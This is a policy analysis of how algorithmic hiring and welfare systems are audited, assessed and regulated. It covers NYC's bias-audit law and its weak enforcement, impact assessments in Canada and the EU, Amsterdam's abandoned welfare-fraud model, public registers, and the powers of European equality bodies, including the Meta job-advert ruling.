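Auditors have a reason to please the companies that hire them, because a dissatisfied client can hire another auditor the next year. Only 11 auditing firms appear in the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, and three of them, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced 56% of the reports. One auditor announced whether tools had "passed", even where most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool. This does not prove that the auditor was lenient, since clients whose tools failed may not have published their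 audits.

The best evidence that it matters who pays the auditor comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and other economists randomly assigned auditors to some factories instead. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors sometimes rechecked their readings. They falsely reported far fewer factories as meeting the pollution standard, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of who pays.

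Employers also have reasons not to publish a bad audit. A claimant's lawyer can use a low published ratio as the starting point for a discrimination case, which can cost the employer far more than the city's fine. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body has offered employers protection from liability for results they publish under a local law. This risk has grown in New York, where an amendment to the state's anti-discrimination law addresses the disparate impact that these audits measure, according to JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*.

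An employer with a bad audit can stop using the tool, as the law's supporters would want. It can also change how it weighs the score and conclude that the law no longer applies. It can commission another audit, because the law requires a summary of only the "most recent" one. Or it can keep using the tool and post nothing, which is illegal but hard to detect. For an employer worried about a bad result, the safest course is not to commission an audit at all.

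The public record therefore probably makes the tools look better than they are. Suppose 30 of 100 covered tools have a low ratio, and employers publish half of the good results but only a tenth of the bad ones. The public would then see 38 audits, three of which (8%) have a low ratio, compared with 30% of all the tools. Real employers are evidently less selective, since half the published audits did include a low ratio, but nobody knows how many worse audits went unpublished.

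Connecticut has tried to make bias testing less legally risky for employers. Its Senate Bill 5, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices but not audits. It lets courts and the state's human rights commission consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). This gives employers a reason to test without requiring them to do so.

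### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible breaches. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Both write for DCI, which sells these audits and gains from stricter enforcement.

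Nobody has ruled on the 17 possible breaches, so some may turn out to be lawful. But the sample is skewed in employers' favor, because the department took the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made. The Comptroller found these problems among companies that had made some effort to comply, and the figures don't cover those that had posted no audit.

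The department relied on complaints, and it received only two about these tools in the whole period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026), an AI-assisted local news report. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Lost calls can't fully explain the low number, because if the city also lost three in four real complaints, the two received would suggest that people made only about eight. A more likely cause is that applicants don't know enough to complain. The department asks them for the name and type of the tool, which someone who never received a notice is unlikely to know.

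Staff did not use their written procedure for investigations, the "Enforcement Workbook". They also did not consult the city's technology office when they judged possible violations, although it had agreed to help. A few months earlier, in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the then commissioner had told the City Council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the job. She described its approach as "education-first".

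In its reply to the Comptroller, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route and record complaints properly, check that employers renew their audits, consult the technology office, and interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding unreported breaches, or fully investigate all the possible breaches the Comptroller had identified. These refusals matter more than the promises, because an agency that waits for complaints will rarely hear about an employer that has posted nothing.

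The department has since changed its leadership and approach. Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, became commissioner after Zohran Mamdani's election as mayor. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's client alert from November, describes a bigger budget, more staff, a new Research and Analytics Division and an interest in algorithmic decisions alongside pricing and subscriptions. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine has also stressed enforcing existing laws. These changes are evidence of a greater capacity to look for breaches of Local Law 144, but a run of penalties against employers that posted no audit would be much better evidence of enforcement.

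The City Council has also been active, mostly on other matters. In November 2025 it voted to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability for the city's own use of AI, according to the New York City Council (2025). New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect city employees. A bill from May 2026, still in committee in June, would put an AI oversight office inside the department to receive complaints and recommend enforcement, so it too would depend heavily on complaints. The bill's official summary, on intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), refers to consumer protection laws and does not mention hiring, so it may do little for job applicants.

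### Proposed repairs

Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the city before they use a covered tool, and that the city keep every audit on one public website. Some employers now overwrite their old audit when they post a new one. Registration would prevent this and make a missing renewal obvious. It would not catch an employer that considers its tool exempt, unless the city also made employers declare the hiring software they use and explain any exemption they claim. Employers would object to the paperwork, with some reason, because much ordinary office software now contains AI features.

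Accreditation would settle who may call themselves an auditor, which Groves and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about widely. A licensing body could also revoke the licence of a firm that invents its data. But it would need an agreed standard for a good audit, which does not yet exist, and its fees and examinations could protect the three firms that already dominate a small market. Licensed auditors would also still depend on their clients for next year's fee. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund, as in Gujarat, would address that dependence more directly, but the city, which struggled to answer phone calls, would have to run the scheme.

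Audit standards would remove much of the present variation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) observes that the rules leave the auditor, or some future standards body, to decide how to access the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam and colleagues, 2024) proposes borrowing from financial auditing, where an auditor checks a company against criteria fixed in advance and must reach a conclusion. Lam and colleagues have developed such criteria for Local Law 144, drawing partly on their experience conducting these audits.

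Some standards would be uncontroversial, such as a ban on random scores or a rule that results must be based on the threshold the employer actually uses. Setting a pass mark is harder. Without one, auditors make up their own, but an official one would probably be the four-fifths rule, which courts do not treat as the legal test. Companies would aim for a ratio of 0.8 and advertise the certificate. A pass mark would also make it more tempting for auditors to try different datasets and time periods until the figures look acceptable.

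Better access would help auditors find the causes of bias. Most can at best send inputs to a system and look at the outputs. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider, for future laws, an arrangement in which the auditor can run any test on the system's inner workings through a secure connection, without seeing the vendor's code or model weights. This would partly address vendors' concerns about trade secrets, but not their concerns about applicants' personal data. The larger problem in New York is that the law binds employers, who can't give auditors access to the inner workings of a system they only rent. Groves and colleagues found that auditors had trouble getting even ordinary data on outcomes from employers and vendors. A city could start by requiring that data, since results for each position would reveal more than current audits do, and auditors wouldn't need access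 to the model's inner workings to get them.

Independent researchers are the only auditors here with no client to please, but they either need a vendor's consent, as the pymetrics team did, or risk a lawsuit by testing hiring sites with fictitious applicants. A law could give approved researchers a right to data and protect good-faith testers from lawsuits. Applicants might reasonably object to strangers reading their records, even if anonymized, and vendors might respond by recording less. Researchers also study what interests them, so some tools would get much attention and others none. Their work could supplement a mandatory audit but not replace it.

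Continuous monitoring is one way to keep audit evidence current. A vendor can change its model the day after an audit, and some of the 2024 audits seem to have reused data from the same period as the year before. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software from their own company, Eticas, that automates the calculations for Local Law 144, so repeating them every month need not cost much. They also report problems with the reliability of the data, and automation cannot supply the race of applicants who did not state it.

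Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a fair tool gets a significance test every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real gaps, especially at employers with few applicants each month. Even when an alarm proves real, Local Law 144 doesn't require the employer or the department to act on it.

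## What can an impact assessment achieve before a system is used?

New York's audit law measures tools that employers already use, whereas an impact assessment comes before a system goes into use.

Impact assessment comes from environmental law. Since 1970, the US National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, and the alternatives, before going ahead. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Act requires agencies to consider environmental harm but not to avoid it. Data-protection law later adopted the approach. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an assessment of any data processing likely to put people's rights at high risk, and an organisation that cannot reduce the risk must consult the data protection authority before processing begins.

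Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) proposed a version of the impact assessment for public agencies' algorithms in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a report for the AI Now Institute, then at New York University. An agency would conduct a self-assessment of a system before acquiring it, disclose the system, take public comments, allow a period for legal challenges on due-process grounds, and renew the assessment later. Reisman and colleagues wanted the process to determine "where – or if" such systems were acceptable. Canada and the EU have since adopted the self-assessment but not the comment and challenge periods.

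An impact assessment examines the plan for a system: its purpose and data, the people it will affect, what staff will do with its output and how someone can complain. It draws on documents, forecasts, tests on past records and the views of those affected. Assessors of the American health-care algorithm could have asked why it predicted costs instead of illness. But an assessment can't count the people a system wrongly rejects, because that requires results from its use, which an audit examines.

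### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets rules for the federal administration, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. Federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions, such as granting a benefit or a permit, must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. They answer its roughly 100 questions during design and again before launch, and must publish the results. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* calls the assessment "checklist-style".

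Most of the questions concern risk. They cover the reasons for automating, the type of algorithm, the source of the data, and how serious and reversible the decision's effects are. Each answer adds points, and the raw impact score is the total as a percentage of the maximum. The other questions give points for mitigation, such as consulting people, testing the data for bias and providing a way to appeal. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points may reduce its raw score by 15%.

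The final score sets the impact level, and the level determines the department's duties. These were some of the main ones in the directive's 2023 version:

| Impact level | Score | Final decision | Outside review | Special approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (little or none) | 0–25% | Software may decide alone | None | None |
| II (moderate) | 26–50% | Software may decide alone | At least one expert | None |
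| III (high) | 51–75% | A person must decide | At least one expert | The department's deputy head |
| IV (very high) | 76–100% | A person must decide | At least two experts | The Treasury Board |

The design's great merit is that a department's answers affect what its software is allowed to do. But departments fill in the questionnaire themselves, so this also gives them a reason to answer in their own favour. For example, a system with a raw score of 55% is at level III. If the department claims enough mitigation, the score falls to about 47%, or level II, and the software may then make decisions on its own.

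Compliance is hard to judge. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found few references to completed assessments in the federal government's public list of AI systems. They also cite a count of 303 automated tools, of which only 4%, or about 12, had a public government assessment. Neither finding gives a rate of non-compliance, because some tools, such as a translation tool or an office chatbot, may not need an assessment.

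### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to carry out the impact assessment, on the assumption that they know the setting and the people affected. In the text adopted in 2024, this duty applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, for every kind of high-risk system except those in critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses a system for credit scoring or for pricing life or health insurance.

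*European Policy Guidelines on AI and Algorithm-Driven Discrimination* (Shrishak and Pénicaud, 2025) points out that private employers that screen job applicants are therefore exempt. They may still need a data-protection assessment under the GDPR. A 2024 Colorado law would have required assessments from private employers too, but the state has since repealed that duty.

Before first using the system, the deployer must describe:

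- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the groups of people likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- the arrangements for human oversight;
- what it will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The institution using the system must then notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act, using a questionnaire that the EU's AI Office is to draft. It may build on an earlier assessment, including one by the vendor. Public authorities must also put a summary in an EU database. The public will not see summaries from policing, migration, asylum and border control. It will not see summaries from private lenders and insurers either, because they have no duty to register.

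Article 27 does not require the deployer to compare outcomes between groups, consult anyone or wait for approval. The Act's preamble says only that deployers "could" involve affected groups and independent experts. A welfare agency could write that its model may disadvantage disabled claimants, describe a complaints procedure, submit the form and start using the model. Discrimination law would still apply, but someone would have to invoke it. Shrishak and Pénicaud warn that the forms may not reveal which kinds of discrimination a deployer tested for or how it defined the groups. Nobody can yet check how the assessments work in practice, because amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems.

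The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, has a more demanding method called HUDERIA. The organisation using it first analyses the context, then engages the people affected, assesses the severity and probability of harm, and writes a mitigation plan that it must keep reviewing. Engagement is a stage of HUDERIA, whereas Article 27 makes it optional. But HUDERIA itself is voluntary. The Council's AI convention requires states to have some framework for managing risk, and they can use a different one.

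### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

The best-documented test of careful preparation took place in Amsterdam. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers had been choosing which applications to investigate, and more than half of those investigations found no wrongdoing. An investigation can harm even an applicant who is cleared, because officials may demand bank records, delay payments and visit homes unannounced.

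Amsterdam wanted fewer investigations, with more of them finding real problems. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 people spared debt collection, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished investigation by Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw*.

Smart Check used 15 inputs, including assets, past benefit claims and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and scored each application. Applications that scored above 0.56 were sent for investigation.

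The city carried out three assessments of the model, one for data protection, one for human rights and one for AI in general. Its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. But in March 2022 the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city to stop. It argued that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory, that the city was using too much personal data to find a small number of irregularities, and that the public had no democratic control. It noted that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables and continued the project.

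The first bias test used applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before automating a task. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

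Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
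| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. That aim is defensible, but the measure understated the gap among people who had done nothing wrong. Non-Dutch applicants in that group were 1.7 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be flagged, compared with 1.3 times on the city's measure. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data counted as needing investigation, against 47% of the Dutch, which left proportionately fewer non-Dutch applicants to flag wrongly. The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the fourth measure, the same conflict between measures that arose over COMPAS.

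The data scientists then reweighted the training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose applications had needed investigation and more to those whose applications had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The model now wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants about equally often, but the gap on the fourth measure grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

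**The live pilot** ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than other applicants. Investigations increased, but the share that found a problem barely changed. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold for flagging applications was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of benefit recipients. A higher threshold would have reduced flags, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

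The city gives a more favourable account of the model, reporting on openresearch.amsterdam that Smart Check appeared to outperform the old method, that false positives fell and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The disagreement is difficult to settle. Lighthouse Reports says that the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, which ruled out a direct comparison, but the main article of the same investigation describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. The journalists also relied on totals that the city calculated for them, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

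An impact assessment could plausibly be inconclusive about bias. Suppose a pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the system wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. It would have wrongly flagged about 22% more women than men, but chance could explain a difference of that size (z = 1.4).

In November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the city and had once led the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, recommended ending the project. He argued that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that nobody had shown enough benefit to justify that risk. The project's manager wanted about 12 more months of testing. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The city council agreed the following April.

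### What the preparation achieved, and what it cost

The model passed the written assessments and the tests on past applications, but fell short of expectations in use. Amsterdam stopped the model because the city had run a short live trial, had required that the model not discriminate, and had a politician who expected to answer for the result. The earlier work was still useful because it had produced that requirement and the methods for testing it. But if Amsterdam had treated its assessments as the last step before full deployment, many more people would have faced needless investigations. The trial also exposed real applicants to that risk.

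The Participation Council had reached the same conclusion 20 months earlier. It hadn't predicted which groups the model would disadvantage, and the project manager doubts that the council would have approved any version. But its objection about proportionality didn't depend on the bias tests. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, it is reasonable to ask whether the city should score every applicant, even if the model's errors are spread evenly across groups.

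The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The total was less than three months of the projected savings, and would have covered the minimum compensation of €30,000 for only 18 parents in the childcare-benefits scandal. The preparation was therefore cheap if it averted even a small scandal. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, and some of her colleagues suggested that the city might instead have spent the money on staff to contact the residents it was trying to reach.

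Stopping also returned applicants to the caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. No group of caseworkers could prove with certainty that it doesn't discriminate, so a city that demands this only of software will tend to keep whatever bias it already has. A fairer assessment would test the old process in the same way and require a plan to correct any bias found, whether or not the model was used.

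### Public registers

Reisman and colleagues paired assessments with public notice of the systems that agencies use or plan to use. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to publish registers of such systems, and the Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022.

Dutch public bodies decide for themselves which algorithms to register, so the national register can make the most open city look like the heaviest user. By September 2025 it contained 1,074 algorithms, 662 of them from municipalities. Amsterdam had listed 66 and Rotterdam 18, although Rotterdam's audit office has identified at least 60 advanced and possibly risky algorithms there. Bagchi (2025) found in *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten*, a study for Bits of Freedom, that Breda had listed none. Journalists had shown in 2024 that Breda used dragnet methods to look for fraud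 in poor neighbourhoods, without a legal basis and against the advice of its own data protection officer.

Even Amsterdam's entries have gaps. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the English version of the Smart Check entry, marks the model as out of use but gives none of the pilot's results. It still includes the claims from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally and judges applications better than staff do. Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* lists an "impactful" face-comparison system as in use but leaves the impact assessment field blank.

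Canada published its first federal register in November 2025, and Das and colleagues analysed all 409 systems in it. The systems come from 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies. About 86% are for government staff, and 24.4% of the entries don't specify the data used. One border-agency tool draws on 28 banks of personal data to flag high-risk travellers and goods, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers check the matches. Chinook, a tool that immigration officers have used to process visa and permit applications, does not appear under that name. Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability". They studied only the entries, so some departments may have better safeguards than their entries describe.

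New York City also depends on what its agencies choose to report. In 2026 the State Comptroller followed up a 2023 audit and found that the city had only partly carried out the audit's recommendations, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, and some risk assessments took place on a "consultative or voluntary basis". The city's annual report in March listed a record number of tools, which could reflect better reporting, wider use or both. The new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, meant to evaluate agencies' tools and take public complaints, was due by June. By late summer it had six budgeted posts and had announced no plans.

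### Does self-assessment become paperwork?

The main criticism of impact assessments is that an organisation that wants a system will write whatever justifies it. Bagchi found some evidence for this after asking the ten largest Dutch cities for their assessments of fraud-detection and risk-profiling algorithms. Some cities had never made an assessment, and others had made very thin ones. Evidence that assessments change decisions comes mostly from individual cases such as Smart Check. These cases may understate the effect of assessments, because a project that officials drop early often leaves no public trace.

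Publishing assessments is the easiest remedy. Eight of the ten Dutch cities missed the legal deadline for answering Bagchi's requests, which is a good reason to make publication automatic. Bagchi recommends this and rejects the argument that it would reveal sensitive information. However, officials may write less candidly for the public. Publication would help most if assessments had to include forecasts, such as the largest expected gap in wrongful flags between men and women, that outsiders could check against the results of a trial.

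Participation changed Smart Check's inputs but not the decision to proceed. The council's role was advisory, so the city could ignore its central objection. A duty to publish a reasoned reply would have made the objection harder to ignore. It is also hard to win over welfare recipients by adding safeguards afterwards. A study described in Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* found that a hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust in AI only slightly, and it recommends involving vulnerable groups in the design. However, trust is a poor measure of success because people may trust an unfair system or distrust a fair one.

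The result of an **outside review** depends on the question the reviewer is asked. Deloitte and the city's privacy bodies approved the project, whereas de Zwart asked whether the city should score welfare applicants at all and advised against it. A reviewer who checked only whether the team followed good practice would have had little to criticise in Amsterdam. Reviewers paid by the organisation also have the same reason to please their client as New York's bias auditors do.

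**The power to block a system** matters most, because the other remedies only produce advice. Breda's data protection officer gave the right advice and the city disregarded it. Canada's directive gives the Treasury Board a veto over level IV systems, but whether a system reaches that level depends on the department's own answers. Under Article 27, the regulator receives a notification but has no decision to make. Amsterdam's alderman had the power to stop the project and used it, but only after live results came in. A veto is therefore more useful if it applies both before a trial and again before full use, and if the grounds for stopping are written down before anyone has seen the results.

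## Which public bodies can investigate, and with what powers?

Amsterdam's alderman could stop Smart Check because the project belonged to the city. When a private company runs a system, or an agency wants to keep one, an outside body has to step in. Its effectiveness depends on whether it can obtain information, test the system, decide whether someone broke the law, and impose a penalty or stop the system's use. Few bodies can do all of this, and those that specialise in discrimination are usually weakest at imposing penalties or stopping a system's use.

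The table gives typical powers, which vary between countries and between US states.

| Body | Obtain information | Test a system | Decide a case | Penalise or stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU market surveillance authority | Yes, including training data | Yes | Yes, under the AI Act | Yes |
| EU data protection authority | Yes, where personal data are involved | Can audit | Yes, under data-protection law | Yes |
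| EU equality body | Depends on national law | Only through a market surveillance authority | Yes, but often only as an opinion | Rarely |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Yes, where personal data are involved | Can audit | Yes, under data-protection law | Yes |
| UK Equality and Human Rights Commission | Yes, in a formal investigation | No special power | Can find that an organisation broke equality law | No fines, but can seek a court order |
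| US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | Yes, by subpoena | No special power | Its findings do not bind private employers | Only by settlement or through a court |
| US state attorney general | Yes, by subpoena or similar demand | No special power | No | Only by settlement or through a court |

### Three kinds of authority in the European Union

Under the AI Act, market surveillance authorities check whether vendors and deployers have met their duties. The role comes from product-safety law, where these authorities take dangerous toys and appliances off sale. Each member state appoints one or more authorities. Usually, financial supervisors cover banks' systems and data protection authorities cover those used in policing and migration. A market surveillance authority can demand a vendor's documentation and training data, and its source code if other ways of checking have failed.

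Data protection authorities enforce the GDPR, which requires organisations to have a lawful reason to use people's data and to use it fairly. They can inspect premises, order an organisation to stop processing data, and fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In 2021 Italy's authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million over the software that managed its riders. It also ordered the company to prevent customer ratings, which affected riders' access to work, from leading to discrimination.

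Equality bodies apply discrimination law itself. If a hiring tool rejects too many disabled applicants, the market surveillance authority would ask whether the vendor had checked its training data for bias, and the data protection authority would ask whether the employer could lawfully use the applicants' data. Only the equality body would ask directly whether the tool unjustifiably disadvantaged disabled people. The vendor and employer could satisfy the other two authorities even if the tool was discriminatory.

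Amendments to the AI Act that the European Union adopted in July 2026 gave the AI Office, part of the European Commission, sole responsibility for enforcing the Act against the vendors of two groups of systems. The first is most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, such as a chatbot that runs on its maker's own language model. The second is AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the change to 2 August 2026. National authorities still oversee employers that only use such systems.

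The AI Office can enter business premises, copy data, order a company to explain its system, and impose fines. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to act. The Office must say within four months whether it will, and give reasons if it declines. It will need the adequate resources promised in the amendments, because in 2025 it had about 125 staff for all its work, including supervising general-purpose models.

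### Article 77: documents first, then a test

Article 77 connects equality bodies to the authorities with technical powers. Under the 2024 version, a body that protects fundamental rights could request the documentation the Act requires for listed high-risk systems, and only had to tell the market surveillance authority that it had done so. Under the 2026 version, the equality body sends its request to the market surveillance authority, which must share what it holds and, where necessary, get the rest from the vendor or deployer "without undue delay".

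The amendment also widened the right in some respects. The right now covers information as well as documentation, entitles the equality body to a machine-readable copy, and no longer refers only to the listed high-risk uses. The gain may be modest in practice, because the Act requires detailed records mainly for high-risk systems.

In EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), nine campaign groups object to the new route, arguing that relying on another authority will delay access and weaken independent oversight, especially of systems used by police and migration agencies. According to the amendment's preamble, however, equality bodies keep any power they already have to question companies directly, so the effect depends on national law. An equality body that can already demand documents loses little and may gain help from an authority with technical staff. One without that power must now wait for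 that authority, which has other priorities and does not have to respond within a set number of days.

If the documents do not settle whether discrimination occurred, the equality body can make a reasoned request for a test. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that this provision did not change. The market surveillance authority must organise the test "within a reasonable time" and involve the equality body closely. If a vendor's file reports an impact ratio of 0.92 for women across all its clients, for example, the equality body could ask for separate results for each job, or for a test of how a timed game scores people with a hand tremor. The right to a test covers only high-risk systems.

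If the authority finds that a system breaches the Act, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, usually within 15 working days. If a high-risk system complies with the Act but still threatens fundamental rights, the authority must order measures to remove the risk. A vendor could therefore have to change a discriminatory product even if the product complies with the Act.

The equality body must keep what it learns confidential, including trade secrets and source code, which may limit what it can pass to a victim's lawyer. It will also have little to request before 2 December 2027, when the postponed duties for hiring, credit and welfare systems begin. The amending regulation gives the late establishment of national authorities as one reason for the postponement.

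### New minimum standards for equality bodies

EU law has required member states to have equality bodies since 2000, but largely let each state decide their powers. Two directives set minimum standards in 2024. *Council Directive (EU) 2024/1499* covers discrimination based on race or ethnic origin, discrimination at work based on religion, disability, age or sexual orientation, and some kinds of sex discrimination. Directive 2024/1500 sets the same standards for sex equality in employment and self-employment.

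An equality body may not take instructions from the government or anyone else, and must control its own money, staff and internal structure. It may be part of a ministry if safeguards protect its independence.

**Resources.** States must give the body the people, technology and money it needs to do all its work effectively. Under the preamble, this should include the means to assess automated systems, but neither directive sets a minimum budget or number of staff.

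An equality body must be able to open an inquiry and have "effective rights" to the documents it needs to establish whether discrimination occurred. A state may instead give the inquiry to another authority, and the equality body then receives only information about the results.

**Decisions.** States choose whether equality bodies issue binding decisions or non-binding opinions. States that choose opinions must create a way to follow them up, such as a duty to reply. The directives do not require states to let equality bodies impose fines.

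Every equality body must be able to submit observations to a court. It must also be able to do at least one of the following: sue on behalf of victims, support a victim's case, or sue in its own name. The EU's highest court has confirmed that discrimination can exist without an identified victim, but the directives do not require states to let their equality bodies sue in their own name.

States had until 19 June 2026 to put the standards into national law. In July, the European Commission announced proceedings against 22 of the 27 member states for not reporting that they had fully done so, in *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*. The other five were Bulgaria, Italy, Latvia, Slovenia and Sweden. The 22 states had two months to reply. The Commission can later take a state to court and ask for financial penalties, according to *The EU takes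 legal action against Member States*, a guide from the disability network ENIL.

An equality body can still have powers if its country missed the deadline. The Netherlands and France both missed it, and their equality bodies have produced two of the best-known European rulings on algorithmic discrimination. But the late states include most of those whose equality bodies may lack a firm legal right to documents, and the 2026 version of Article 77 relies on other laws to provide that right.

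### Facebook's job adverts, from test to ruling

An advertiser on Facebook can choose a broad audience, but Facebook's algorithm selects who in that audience sees the advert. Meta, Facebook's owner, has stopped advertisers in many countries from targeting job adverts by sex, but this restriction does not control whom the algorithm then selects.

The campaign group Global Witness tested the second stage by posting adverts for real jobs in several countries, without asking Facebook to favour men or women. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men saw 90.9% of the adverts for stereotypically male jobs, such as mechanic, and women saw 78.6% of those for stereotypically female ones, such as preschool teacher. If the audience contained equal numbers of men and women, a woman's chance of seeing a "male" job was about a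 tenth of a man's:

9.1% / 90.9% = 0.10

A man was about 27% as likely as a woman to see a "female" job. This figure combines several countries, so it does not measure the gap in any one country.

Global Witness worked with the Dutch group Bureau Clara Wichmann and the French group Fondation des Femmes, which filed four complaints against Meta in 2023. Both equality bodies could choose whether to investigate, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*.

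On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs Facebook's advertising in Europe, had indirectly discriminated against users on the basis of sex. *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, by the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, sets out the reasoning. The Institute treated displaying job adverts as a service under Dutch equality law, which the provider must offer without discrimination. It then accepted the Global Witness tests as enough to create a presumption of discrimination, so Meta had to disprove it.

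Meta acknowledged that a user's sex could be one of the algorithm's inputs, and did not show that using it had no stereotyping effect. The Institute also held that Meta had a duty to monitor the algorithm for stereotyping and counteract any it found, and had not shown that it did. This reasoning matters beyond Facebook because the complainants succeeded without seeing the code. The law required Meta to answer for a pattern that an outsider with an advertising account could demonstrate.

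When Global Witness made similar allegations in Britain, Facebook said in its defence that its system tries to show people the adverts that will interest them most. That aim is legitimate, but the system learns what interests people partly from past clicks. If women click on adverts for mechanic jobs slightly less often than men, the system can show them fewer of those adverts, which gives them fewer chances to click. A company using this defence would still need to show that it could not serve users' interests with a smaller gap between the adverts shown to women and men.

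The ruling does not bind Meta, but experts cited in Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* think a court would have to consider the Institute's findings if the case went further. A Dutch lawyer cited in the article thinks the data protection authority could then fine Meta or order it to change the algorithm.

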